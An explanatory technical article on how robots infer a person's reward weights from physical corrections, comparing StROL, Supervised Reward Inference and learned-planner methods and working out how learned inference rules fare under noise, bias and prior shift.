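# How learned rules for inferring a person's reward weights cope with noise, bias and unexpected preferences

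## How does a robot infer what a person wants from their actions?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do. A person might demonstrate a task, choose between two recordings of a robot at work, or push the robot's arm. The robot treats each action as evidence about a reward function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to robot states the person likes better. It uses an inference rule to estimate this function from the actions, then plans its motion to maximize the reward. Engineers can write the inference rule by hand or fit it to examples of people whose preferences they already know, which makes it a learned rule. Because a real person's true preferences can't be observed directly, the examples usually come from simulated people, which are programs whose preferences, clumsiness and habits the designer has chosen. How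 well a learned rule works for a real person depends a good deal on how closely that person resembles the simulated ones.

Robots usually handle contact with impedance control, which doesn't treat a push as evidence of what the person wants. The arm yields like a spring and then returns to its planned path, so a person who dislikes the path has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people often push on purpose, because they think the robot is doing the task wrongly, so the push should change how the robot does the rest of the task. In their experiment, ten people corrected a robot arm in three household tasks, using both impedance control and a method that learned from their pushes. When the arm learned, people used less force, spent less time correcting it, and got motion closer to what the experimenters had told them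 to teach.

### Features and reward weights

In an example from *StROL* ("Stabilized and Robust Online Learning"; Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm carries a cup across a table that has a pitcher of water on it. The planned path runs close to the pitcher, and the person beside the robot pushes the arm away. A version of this example with two features is enough to show how the robot infers what the person wants.

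A feature is a measurable property of the robot's state. Here, d is the cup's distance from the pitcher and h is its height above the table, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum, R = θ₁d + θ₂h. The reward weights θ₁ and θ₂ express how much the person cares about each feature and whether they want more or less of it. In this example, the person's true weights, written θ*, are (0.5, −0.1). This person wants the cup well away from the pitcher and, less urgently, wants it kept low, since a cup that slips from a height breaks.

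A linear reward is a strong simplification. If a person cares about the tilt of the cup, no choice of θ₁ and θ₂ can express that preference, and a robot with only these two features will still interpret the person's pushes as information about distance and height.

### The online update

The robot has no access to θ*. It keeps a single running estimate θ and revises it after each push:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α g

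The learning rate α is a positive number that scales the step. The term g depends on what the person did and gives the step its direction. A common choice for g, the gradient rule, compares the state x_H that the arm reaches with the push and the state x_R that it would have reached without it. The rule moves the weights in the direction that most increases the reward of x_H over that of x_R. For a linear reward this direction is just the difference in features:

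g = φ(x_H) − φ(x_R)

where φ(x) is the list of feature values in state x. If the push raised a feature, the weight on that feature goes up; if the push lowered it, the weight goes down. Other formulas for g are possible, and Mehta and colleagues add to this one a neural network trained on simulated people.

Say the robot starts from θ = (0.2, −0.1). Its weight on height is exactly right, and its weight on distance is too small. Left alone, the arm would next be at d = 0.3 and h = 0.4. A clean push moves it to d = 0.6 and leaves the height at 0.4. Then g = (0.3, 0), and with α = 1 the new estimate is (0.5, −0.1), which is θ*. But a jointed arm is awkward to push straight sideways, and suppose this person also lifts it a little, so that the cup arrives at d = 0.6 and h = 0.6. Now g = (0.3, 0.2), and

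θ(1) = (0.2, −0.1) + (0.3, 0.2) = (0.5, 0.1)

The distance weight is correct. The height weight has changed sign, so a robot that began by keeping the cup low will now prefer to carry it high. The person did not intend the lift, but the gradient rule cannot separate the intended part of a push from the rest.

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and it is still a problem. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture, any of which could be what the person cared about. Their remedy is to replay the same motion while the person moves the objects instead, so that only an object can explain the change. Losey and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, updating only the weight of the feature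 that changed most. This corrects the estimate in the cup example, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, but it would fail with a clumsier lift. In their simulation, a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With real users, however, when only the height of the cup needed correcting, the one-at-a-time robot ended with a significantly worse height than the robot that updated every weight.

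The gradient rule requires only that the pushed state be better than the unpushed one, not that it be ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, build on the same distinction, using 876 corrections from 120 people. They treat each corrected motion as preferable to the motion it replaced, but not as the best the person could imagine, and find such comparisons particularly effective for inferring the person's goal.

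### Simulated people

Training or testing an inference rule takes a large supply of people whose θ* the designer knows. Mehta and colleagues generate them with a short recipe:

u = u* + δ,  δ ~ N(ε, σ),  θ* ~ P(θ)

The program first draws θ* from a prior P(θ), the probability distribution over reward weights that the designer assumes before seeing any action. For the cup, the prior might have two peaks, one for people who want the robot to avoid the pitcher and one for people who do not care. The program then finds the ideal action u* for θ* and adds a deviation δ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ε and spread σ. The bias ε is the part of the deviation that repeats from one push to the next, while σ sets the size of the noise, which is random and has no preferred direction.

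The ideal action u* is the push that brings the robot's next estimate as close as possible to θ*, given the rule the robot uses. An ideal person therefore not only knows what they want but also teaches this particular robot perfectly. In the worked example, the clean push is u*, and the lift comes from δ.

Averaging over many pushes corrects for noise but not for bias. Suppose the person in the example keeps pushing and a push landing exactly on θ* is always available. With α = 1, each new estimate is then θ* plus whatever change in features δ caused. If the lift is pure noise, the height weight scatters around −0.1 and its average over many pushes comes out right. If the lift is a constant bias of 0.2, the height weight is 0.1 after the first push and still 0.1 after the twentieth, because each time the person tries to lower the cup by 0.2, they also raise it by 0.2. The simulated person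 of Losey and colleagues, who pulled the cup towards their body, was both noisy and biased, so we can't tell from the figures of 5.24 and 3.56 how much each contributed.

### Boltzmann rationality

The more common model of an imperfect person makes the chance of a mistake depend on what the mistake costs. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward:

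p(u | θ*) = exp(β R(u, θ*)) / Σ exp(β R(u′, θ*))

Here R(u, θ*) is the reward that action u leads to, and the sum runs over all the actions u′ the person could have taken. The coefficient β measures how rational the person is. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, β = 0 gives uniformly random choices, and choices approach the optimum as β grows. For example, the person with weights (0.5, −0.1) might choose between leaving the arm alone, for a reward of 0.11, and giving the clean push, for a reward of 0.26. With β = 10 the person pushes about 82% of the time, and with β = 50 more than 99.9% of the time.

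*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this one formula to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off. The paper justifies the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that adds the least further assumption (the one with maximum entropy) if we assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward. It is still the standard model in work on language models that learn from human comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

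Losey and colleagues show that the gradient rule approximates Boltzmann inference. They assume that the probability of a person intending a path is exponential in the path's reward minus a penalty for straying from the robot's plan. Bayes' rule would turn each push into an updated distribution over all possible θ, but that calculation is too slow to run while somebody is holding the arm. They therefore approximate the denominator, which makes the logarithm of a push's probability equal to the reward gained by the push, apart from a term without θ. They place a normal prior with variance α around the robot's initial estimate and keep only the most probable θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the online update again, but with features totalled along a whole path instead of the features of one state. The learning rate is therefore the variance of the prior, and a large α assumes that people's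 weights may lie far from the initial estimate. The approximation did slightly worse than a fuller Bayesian calculation in the one small problem where they could run both. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalized regret (the reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate) was 0.62 with the approximation and 0.55 with the fuller calculation.

Boltzmann rationality predicts habits poorly. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a person who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the reward is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each deviation as an independent mistake. The same problem arises with a person who always lifts the cup. Lowering β makes the lift less surprising, but it also makes every other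 mistake less surprising. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested simulated people with systematic biases and found that fitting β to the person was useful but could not always capture the behaviour. The recipe with ε and σ can represent a constant lift, but it draws deviations without regard to how much reward the person loses, which is hard to believe of someone holding a full cup over a laptop.

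### Three ways for people to differ from the training data

With either model, a simulated population is a joint distribution over reward weights and actions:

p(θ*, u) = p(θ*) · p(u | θ*)

The factor p(θ*) is the prior, and p(u | θ*) describes how people with weights θ* act. (In full, the action also depends on where the arm is and, for an ideal teacher, on the robot's current estimate.) A learned rule is trained on examples drawn from one such product, called its training distribution.

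Prior shift is a change in p(θ*). For example, the training population might include only people who want the pitcher avoided or are indifferent to it, while a new user wants the cup held right beside the pitcher for filling. Changes in noise and bias alter p(u | θ*) but not p(θ*). With a larger σ, the person's hand is less steady. A different ε means a different habit, such as a lift that was absent from the training examples. Mehta and colleagues test these changes in simulation by raising the noise and bias and replacing the prior.

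The robot, however, observes only u, so it cannot tell from a run of upward pushes alone whether people want the cup high or are lifting it without meaning to.

### Parameter error and regret

Parameter error is the straight-line distance between the true weights and the estimate, ‖θ* − θ‖. Regret is the reward of the best possible path minus the reward of the path the robot plans with its estimate, both calculated with the true weights θ*.

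The two can disagree badly. For example, a robot might have three paths of equal duration. The direct path has average features d = 0.3 and h = 0.2, the wide low path has d = 0.7 and h = 0.2, and the wide high path has d = 0.7 and h = 0.8. Under the true weights (0.5, −0.1), these paths earn rewards of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.27 per timestep, so the wide low path is best.

| Estimate θ | Parameter error | Path the robot takes | Regret per timestep |
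|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | 4.59 | wide, low | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.6) | 0.64 | wide, low | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.20 | wide, high | 0.06 |

The estimate (5, −1) is ten times θ*, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The accidental lift produced the estimate with the smallest error, yet that estimate is the only one that leaves the person worse off. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *STARC* that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all behaviour identically, or arbitrarily close and rank it in opposite orders.

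Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the task. The estimate (0.9, −0.6) overrates height relative to distance, but this causes no regret on the three paths above. If a fourth path with d = 0.6 and h = 0 were available, worth 0.30 by the true weights, a robot with that estimate would take it, for a regret of 0.03. The rescaled estimate (5, −1) causes no regret whatever paths are added. Skalse and colleagues propose measuring the distance between reward functions only after removing differences, such as scale, that cannot affect the ranking of behaviour. They prove that the resulting distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, conclude that a robot can waste a question by asking a person for help in narrowing down the weights when every remaining candidate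 leads to the same behaviour.

The gap also appears in experiments with people. In a study of twelve users, Losey and colleagues found that updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the true direction when two features needed correcting. However, the choice of rule had no significant main effect on the regret of the path the arm followed. The users had their hands on the arm, and a person can keep a robot on a good path even when its weights are poor. Mehta and colleagues report parameter error for a driving simulation, where a wrong estimate of the other driver can lead to a collision, and regret for the robot arm, so the effect sizes in the two settings are not directly comparable.

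## How is an inference rule learned from simulated people?

In StROL, the learned part of the rule is a neural network that adjusts the step the gradient rule would take. To train the network, the designer needs a score that separates good steps from bad ones. Mehta and colleagues took this score from control theory, where engineers use it to check that a system settles at the intended point.

### A test for a single step

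They treat the robot's estimate as something that moves at every timestep and should come to rest at the true weights. The distance left to travel is the error:

e = θ* − θ

Write g̃ for the direction in which the new rule moves the estimate, so that the update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + αg̃. The error after the step is then e − αg̃, and the step has helped if ‖e − αg̃‖² is smaller than ‖e‖². The squared error serves as a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that equals zero at the resting point and is positive everywhere else. If every step lowers it, the estimate can't drift away. Multiplying out the square and cancelling ‖e‖² leaves the stability condition:

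α²‖g̃‖² − 2α e·g̃ < 0

The dot product e·g̃ is large when the step points towards θ*, and the term with ‖g̃‖² grows with the step's length. A step therefore passes if it points roughly towards θ* and does not overshoot too much.

In the cup example, the robot starts at (0.2, −0.1) and the person's true weights are (0.5, −0.1), so e = (0.3, 0). The push with the accidental lift gave g = (0.3, 0.2). With α = 1, the left side is 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05, so the push passes. The height weight got worse, but the total error fell from 0.3 to 0.2. If the person had lifted the cup by 0.4, the left side would have been 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, and the push would have failed. A perfectly level push that raises d by 0.7 also fails, because it moves the distance weight from 0.2 to 0.9, which is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is.

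Mehta and colleagues call the set of human actions that pass this test the basin of attraction. In most of control theory, a basin is a set of starting points, not actions. For the person in the example, the gradient rule's basin contains every push whose change in features lies within 0.3 of the ideal change, (0.3, 0). Another rule would respond differently to the same pushes, so its basin would be different. StROL searches for a rule with a larger basin.

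An action inside the basin brings the estimate closer to θ* once, which is weaker than the paper's claim that any such action makes the estimate converge to θ*. With a constant lift of 0.2, for example, the first push satisfies the condition, but in every later push the lift and the person's correction cancel. The left side of the condition is then zero, and learning stalls with the height weight still wrong. The estimate converges only if pushes keep satisfying the condition, by some margin, for as long as any error remains.

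### StROL's training loop

The new rule is the sum of the hand-written one and a correction term:

g̃ = g + ĝ

The correction term ĝ is a network that receives the robot's state, the person's action, the robot's own action and the current estimate. It doesn't receive θ*, which the robot won't have in use. During training, however, the designer knows θ* and can therefore compute e and score each step. Each round of training goes as follows:

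1. The program draws a state, a current estimate θ and, from the prior, true weights θ*.
2. It finds the ideal action u* under the hand-written rule and adds the deviation δ.
3. After repeating these steps until it has a full dataset, it adjusts the network to lower the loss, then starts the next round with an empty dataset.

The loss is the left side of the stability condition, summed over the dataset:

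L = Σ (α²‖g̃‖² − 2α e·g̃)

In the main experiments, the simulated people were noisy but unbiased during training. The noise σ was 10% of the largest possible action for a driving task and 25% for a robot arm. According to the code page of VT-Collab, the Virginia Tech laboratory behind StROL, training on an eight-core computer without a graphics processor took about ten minutes for the simulated arm and 105 for driving.

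The program computes each simulated person's ideal action as if the robot used g, the old rule, although the robot will use g̃, which includes a correction term. This simplifies the optimization because the training data don't depend on the network. However, the simulated people never adapt to a robot that uses g̃, as a real person might after a few pushes.

The network has five fully connected layers, and its last operation keeps the correction ĝ no longer than the gradient step g (‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖). The correction can therefore cancel the step, double its length or turn it by up to a right angle, but cannot reverse it. If the person does not touch the arm, g is zero, so the correction is also zero.

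### The loss as a regression

Mehta and colleagues present their loss as a way to enlarge the basins. Some algebra gives another account of what the network learns. The derivation below uses only the paper's equations, but the paper itself does not make it. Expanding the squared error after one step gives

‖e − αg̃‖² = ‖e‖² − 2α e·g̃ + α²‖g̃‖²

and the last two terms are the loss for one example. Summing over the dataset,

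L = Σ‖e − αg̃‖² − Σ‖e‖²

The second sum does not depend on the network, so training can only lower the first. Since e − αg̃ equals θ* − (θ + αg̃), the first sum is the squared distance between the true weights and the robot's next estimate. Minimizing StROL's loss is therefore ordinary least-squares regression, in which the network predicts θ* from what the robot can see.

The best possible solution to such a problem is the conditional mean, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves for a general joint distribution. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data and no bound on its output would arrive at

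θ + αg̃ = E[θ* | x, u_H, u_R, θ]

where x is the state, u_H the person's action and u_R the robot's. In words, the next estimate would be the average of θ* over all training examples that look the same to the robot. The training distribution determines that average. If the designer had chosen a different prior or a different kind of clumsiness, the same push would lead to a different estimate.

The hand-written rule g does not appear in this solution, because an unbounded correction can subtract g and replace it with anything. In practice g still matters, because it shapes the simulated pushes and gives the network a reasonable starting rule. When Mehta and colleagues removed g and trained a network from scratch, the result was far worse than StROL on the simulated arm. Ideal networks would have the same best solution with or without g, so the gap must come from the limits of real networks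 and their training.

A one-feature version of the cup example shows how the average behaves. Half the simulated people have a distance weight of 0.5 and the rest have a weight of 0. The robot starts from the mean, 0.25, with α = 1. An ideal push raises d by 0.25 if the person wants distance and lowers it by 0.25 if they don't, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, a person whose push changes d by y wants distance with probability 1/(1 + exp(−12.5y)). The conditional mean of the weight is half that probability.

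| Change in d from the push | Next estimate, gradient rule | Next estimate, conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The gradient rule changes the weight in proportion to the push, so a person who pushes too hard teaches the wrong weight. The conditional mean levels off at 0.50 because nobody in the training population wants more than that, so the rest of the push is treated as noise. The result is a larger basin, in which pushes of different sizes teach the same weight. Mehta and colleagues show the same pattern in an example where, after training, one whole region of actions teaches the robot to avoid a laptop and the opposite region teaches it to ignore the laptop. But the conditional mean also gives 0.50 for a person whose true weight is 0.9 and who makes the ideal push of 0.65. StROL's bound would not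 prevent this error, because every correction in the table is smaller than the push it corrects.

The regression view also qualifies the paper's statement that training places as many actions as possible inside the basins, because the loss adds up distances rather than counting actions. Suppose a push leaves d unchanged, and so gives no information about which kind of person is pushing. The conditional mean stays at 0.25 and brings the estimate no closer to anyone. A rule that moved to 0.35 would help half of these people and so place half of their actions inside the basin, but its average loss would be 0.01 instead of 0. Least squares therefore keeps the estimate at 0.25, a weight that no simulated person has.

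The robot keeps only its current estimate, not a record of earlier actions. If the program draws θ in step 1 without regard to θ*, that estimate contains no evidence about what the person wants, and the network can use it only to compute what an ideal push would be. A network trained this way would treat a fifth push like the first, so consistent pushes would not make the robot more certain of a preference.

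Statisticians train networks on simulated data in much the same way. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) uses the term neural Bayes estimator for a network that approximates the best single estimate of a parameter. A related method, neural posterior estimation, returns a whole distribution over parameters. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out that this method also reduces to supervised learning on simulated pairs, given a fixed prior and a simulator.

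According to *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), a trained network approximates the Bayes rule for its own simulator, not a universally optimal rule. *GenSBI* (2026) adds that training builds the prior into the network, so changing the prior requires retraining. If a designer finds out that nearly all users want the pitcher avoided, they only have to edit p(θ*) in an explicit Bayesian calculation, but with StROL they have to generate new simulated people and fit ĝ again. *GenSBI* also warns that the network's answer may be miscalibrated on unfamiliar data without any sign of it. StROL gives a single estimate, with no measure of confidence that could serve as a sign.

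### From behaviour straight to reward

If an inference rule is going to be a regression, the designer could skip the hand-written rule and fit the regression directly, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper treats behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, even when the behaviour is not an attempt to achieve it. Someone who points at a shelf to show where an object should go is not placing it there, so a robot that assumes nearly optimal actions will misread the gesture. A regression can learn what the gesture means as long as gestures and goals are correlated in its data.

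The training data are divided into tasks, each with its own reward function. For every task, the designer supplies some behaviour trajectories, which are sequences of observations, and some states labelled with their rewards. The labelled states need not appear in the trajectories. It is often better to sample them separately, so that they cover all the states the robot might reach when it tries to maximize the inferred reward. When the labels missed some of these states, the method sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without doing the task. In the main experiments, which used a simulated robot arm, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 trajectories and 10,000 labelled states.

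A transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, encodes each trajectory as a list of 100 numbers. A second network, which ignores the order of its inputs, merges these lists into a single description of the task, 256 numbers long. A smaller network then takes this description together with a state and predicts the reward of that state. The robot needs to compute the task description only once, however many states it goes on to evaluate. In training, the program picks tasks at random, encodes a few trajectories from each, and lowers the average of

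(R̂(s, T) − R(s))²

where T is the set of trajectories, R̂ the predicted reward and R the true one. There are no features or weights, so the inferred reward can be any function of the state that the network is able to represent. If the true reward is linear, the link with StROL is close. The average of R(s) given T is then the average of θ* given T, multiplied by the features of s. Predicting rewards and predicting weights therefore have the same ideal solution, though StROL bases its prediction on one push and a running estimate, and Supervised Reward Inference on whole trajectories.

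Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. As the number of training tasks grows without limit, the inferred reward converges to the average of the true reward given the behaviour, and the robot's policy approaches the highest return anyone could expect to achieve from that behaviour. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough tasks, the average loss on the data approaches the expected loss for all settings of the network at once. The best-fitting network therefore approaches the conditional mean. Continuity assumptions extend this to every state and every set of trajectories that training could produce, so that even the largest error shrinks to zero.
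2. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward. If the robot is unsure which of several reward functions is the true one, the policy that does best on average is the one that is optimal for the average reward function.
3. If the inferred reward is within δ of that average everywhere, the robot's policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in return, where γ is the factor by which each timestep discounts future reward. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2. More data make δ smaller, and the bound shrinks with it.

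The theorem is best read as describing an ideal version of the method. It assumes that the network can represent the conditional mean and that training finds the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It also assumes continuous rewards, but in one of the paper's two robot tasks the reward jumps by a large amount at the moment of success.

The inferred weights are also optimal only given the behaviour, so if two kinds of people act identically but want different things, the best answer is still an average of their reward weights. Behaviour can be badly wrong and still be informative. For example, one simulated demonstrator in the experiments can reach towards the mirror image of its goal, and a network that has learned this habit can recover the goal as easily as if the demonstrator had reached for it directly.

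All of this also requires people's behaviour to come from the same distribution when the network is used as it did in training. The convergence result covers only sets of trajectories that the training distribution can produce. Even then, if new users move the way the training population did but for different reasons, the network will still return the training population's average reward for those movements, which may be wrong for the new users.

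### Learning how people plan, then working backwards

The relation can also be learned in the opposite direction, from rewards to behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, train a network to imitate a person's planner, the process that turns a reward function and a description of the world into actions. The robot then searches for the reward function that would make the learned planner produce the person's actions.

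Behaviour alone is not enough to learn a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since the person might have a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. An ambiguity remains, because somebody who perfectly maximizes a reward acts like somebody who perfectly minimizes its negative. Tasks with known rewards resolve this ambiguity, since they show which reward went with which behaviour.

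The experiments used mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. The demonstrators were programs, some optimal and others with a particular bias. For instance, a myopic demonstrator looked only a few moves ahead, and an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping onto a penalty square. The planner was a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the repeated calculation of how much reward each square can lead to. Shah and colleagues first fitted it to 7,000 policies with known rewards, where a policy specifies what the demonstrator would do on every square. They then froze the network and, for each of 1,000 further policies, used gradient descent to adjust the rewards until the planner's output matched the demonstrator's choices.

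A robot that planned with the inferred rewards earned on average 89.5% of the maximum reward. When Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate Boltzmann-rational demonstrators instead of the actual ones, the robot earned 79.7%. With optimal demonstrators, it earned 67.0%. Learning the planner was therefore better than assuming the wrong one. But for an optimal demonstrator, the learned planner recovered 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning.

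The paper's full results support that conclusion for only half of the demonstrators. For the six whose choices had no random noise, the exact calculation averages about 96% and the learned planner 87%. For the six with Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation, which assumed near-optimal choices, averages 48% and the learned planner 92%. An exact planner is worth using only if its assumption about noise is right. Schwarzer and colleagues later ran a version of their direct regression on the same mazes, and it matched or beat the learned planner in every condition, perhaps because a regression can infer a reward without first imitating planning.

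Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards. The network first learns from 7,000 simulated optimal policies, and the program then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator. This method assumes that people are close to optimal. It earned 86.4% on average, but 2.6% without the initial training on optimal policies.

One advantage of learning a planner is that a designer can change the prior p(θ*) afterwards, at least among preferences for which the network imitates people well. The planner models p(u | θ*), the way people with given preferences act, so it doesn't have to learn the prior. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) makes this separation explicit for simple tasks of perception and movement. Its network learns the best action for a simulated person with a given perceptual uncertainty,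 prior belief, movement variability and set of costs. The network needs no example actions, because its loss is the simulated person's own expected cost. A standard Bayesian sampling method then infers these parameters from a real person's responses.

Working backwards takes time. After ten minutes of training, Straub and colleagues needed ten seconds to draw 20,000 samples for a typical dataset of 60 trials. That is quick for analysing an experiment, but slow for a robot responding to a user who is still holding its arm. StROL's correction takes a single pass through a small network.

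### What the designer has to supply

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the network learns | Where the prior over preferences comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| StROL | Features, a hand-written rule, a prior and a human model | A correction to each step of the estimate | During training, through the simulated people |
| Supervised Reward Inference | Behaviour and reward-labelled states from many tasks | The reward of a state, given behaviour | During training, through the mix of tasks in the data |
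| Shah and colleagues, known rewards | Descriptions of the world and policies, some with known rewards | How a person plans | Not part of the planner's target |
| Shah and colleagues, no known rewards | Descriptions of the world, policies and the assumption that people are nearly optimal | Planner and rewards together | No explicit prior |
| Straub and colleagues | A formula for the person's decision problem and a range of parameters | The best action for given parameters | When working backwards from behaviour |

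Mehta and colleagues write that StROL needs neither a prior nor a human model, although accurate ones improve it. VT-Collab tested it without a prior by drawing the training weights from a uniform distribution, with simulated people whose actions had a constant bias. StROL still had lower regret than the rules it was compared with. But a uniform distribution is also a prior. It makes the regression average equally over the whole permitted range of weights, and real people's preferences are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

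Supervised Reward Inference doesn't need a human model written by the designer, but someone must know the rewards behind the behaviour it learns from. In a simulator this is easy, because the program that generates the behaviour also contains the reward function. With real people, an experimenter could assign the goals, as Losey and colleagues did when they told participants what to teach the robot. The data would then contain people's real noise and bias, but the experimenter would still choose the mix of preferences.

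## Why does a rule fitted to some people go wrong with others?

A learned rule discounts every action a little, because part of what a person does is noise. The right discount depends on how noisy people's actions are and how much their preferences vary, so a discount that suits the simulated people the rule was fitted to may not suit others. A robot with a single reward weight can show this, and is simple enough to calculate every error exactly with algebra.

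### A robot with one reward weight

Let θ* be how much a person cares about the cup's distance from the pitcher, on a scale where the average simulated person scores 0. Among the simulated people, θ* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot starts from an estimate of 0, and an ideal push would take the estimate to θ* in one step. Actual pushes miss the ideal by random noise n, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If u is the estimate that a push produces under the gradient rule, then

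u = θ* + n

The gradient rule takes every push at face value, so its average squared error is the variance of the noise, 0.25. A designer who trains on the simulated people can do better with a rule that multiplies u by a factor w. The error of the estimate wu is

wu − θ* = −(1 − w)θ* + wn

and its average square is (1 − w)² + 0.25w². This is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. No other rule does better on these people, since 0.8u is the conditional mean of θ*. To learn it, StROL's network would have to produce a correction of −0.2u, well inside the limit on the length of its corrections.

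*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the general formula for normal models like this one. The best factor is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. Here λ is 0.25, so the best factor is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if people's preferences were twice as spread out and their hands twice as unsteady, because only the ratio matters. If only one of the two changed, the best factor would change too.

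Even among the simulated people, the learned rule does worse than the untrained gradient rule for some. For a person with weight θ*, the learned rule's average squared error is 0.04θ*² + 0.16, which exceeds the gradient rule's 0.25 when θ* is above 1.5 or below −1.5. About 13% of the training population lies outside those limits. Training still produces this rule because the reduction in error for everyone else outweighs the increase for them.

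### The same rule with new people

Suppose the new people's weights have mean m and variance v, and their pushes have a bias b and noise with standard deviation s. The average squared error becomes

[−(1 − w)m + wb]² + (1 − w)²v + w²s²

The term in square brackets is the systematic error, which is the same for every push on average. The next term is the variation between people that the rule misses, and the last is the noise that gets through. The table applies the formula to the training population and to three changes, made one at a time. Its last column gives the error of a rule retrained on the new people.

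| People | Learned rule (w = 0.8) | Untrained rule (w = 1) | Retrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Noise doubled (s = 1) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Prior mean moved to 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Extra noise and bias hurt both of the first two rules, but they hurt the learned rule less. Noise and bias affect the estimate through the push, and the learned rule scales the push down.

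Prior shift, by contrast, hurts only the learned rule. The untrained rule doesn't use a prior over people's weights, so its error stays at 0.25 however far the prior shifts. The learned rule pulls every estimate towards 0, the average of the training population, so it underestimates the new people's weights by 0.4 on average. About 69% of these people have weights beyond the limits of ±1.5. The learned rule loses its advantage once the prior mean has moved by about 1.12, a little more than one standard deviation.

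Of the three changes in the table, only prior shift makes the learned rule worse than the untrained one. A change in noise can also do this if people are steadier than the designer expected. The untrained rule is more accurate when the noise has a standard deviation below a third. With perfectly steady people, the untrained rule makes no error, while the learned rule has an error of 0.04.

### Mismatch cost

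Some of the extra error in the table would occur whatever data the rule was trained on, because a push from a shaky hand carries less information and no rule can recover what is missing. The rest, the mismatch error, is a rule's error on new people minus the error of the same kind of rule trained on those people.

When the noise doubles, the learned rule's error rises by 0.48, from 0.20 to 0.68. The best rule for that noise uses w = 0.5 and has an error of 0.50, so retraining would remove only 0.18 of the increase. No rule that sees a single push could avoid the other 0.30. With a bias of 0.5, the best rule subtracts 0.5 from the push before multiplying by 0.8. With the moved prior, the best rule is 0.8u + 0.4, which pulls estimates towards 2 instead of 0. Both rules bring the error back to 0.20, so all of the error added by the bias or the moved prior comes from using a mismatched rule.

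The three mismatch costs are nearly equal (0.18, 0.16 and 0.16), although the errors themselves are not. Comparing a learned rule with untrained ones, as Mehta and colleagues do to judge StROL, therefore doesn't measure the mismatch cost. Under doubled noise, the learned rule beats the untrained one comfortably but still has the largest mismatch cost in the table.

More observations of a person's behaviour reduce some errors caused by mismatch but not others. If a rule could average ten pushes from the same person, the variance of the noise in the average would fall to 0.025 and the best factor would rise to about 0.98, so the prior would hardly matter. Moving the prior's mean to 2 would add only 0.002 to the squared error. A bias of 0.5 would add 0.24, more than it does with one push, because the rule would discount pushes less. StROL keeps no record of earlier pushes, so it cannot count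 on averaging to reduce the error from a mismatched prior.

### Model error and network error

The rule 0.8u is a perfect solution for its training population. Its mistakes with new people are the ones that exact Bayesian inference would make with the same wrong assumptions. A neural network can make a further mistake, by failing to reproduce exact inference in the first place. For a push u, let g(u) be the network's estimate, f(u) the exact answer under the training assumptions, and f′(u) the best answer for the new people. Then

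g(u) − f′(u) = [g(u) − f(u)] + [f(u) − f′(u)]

The bracket with g is the network error, and the other is the model error. They can add up or partly cancel.

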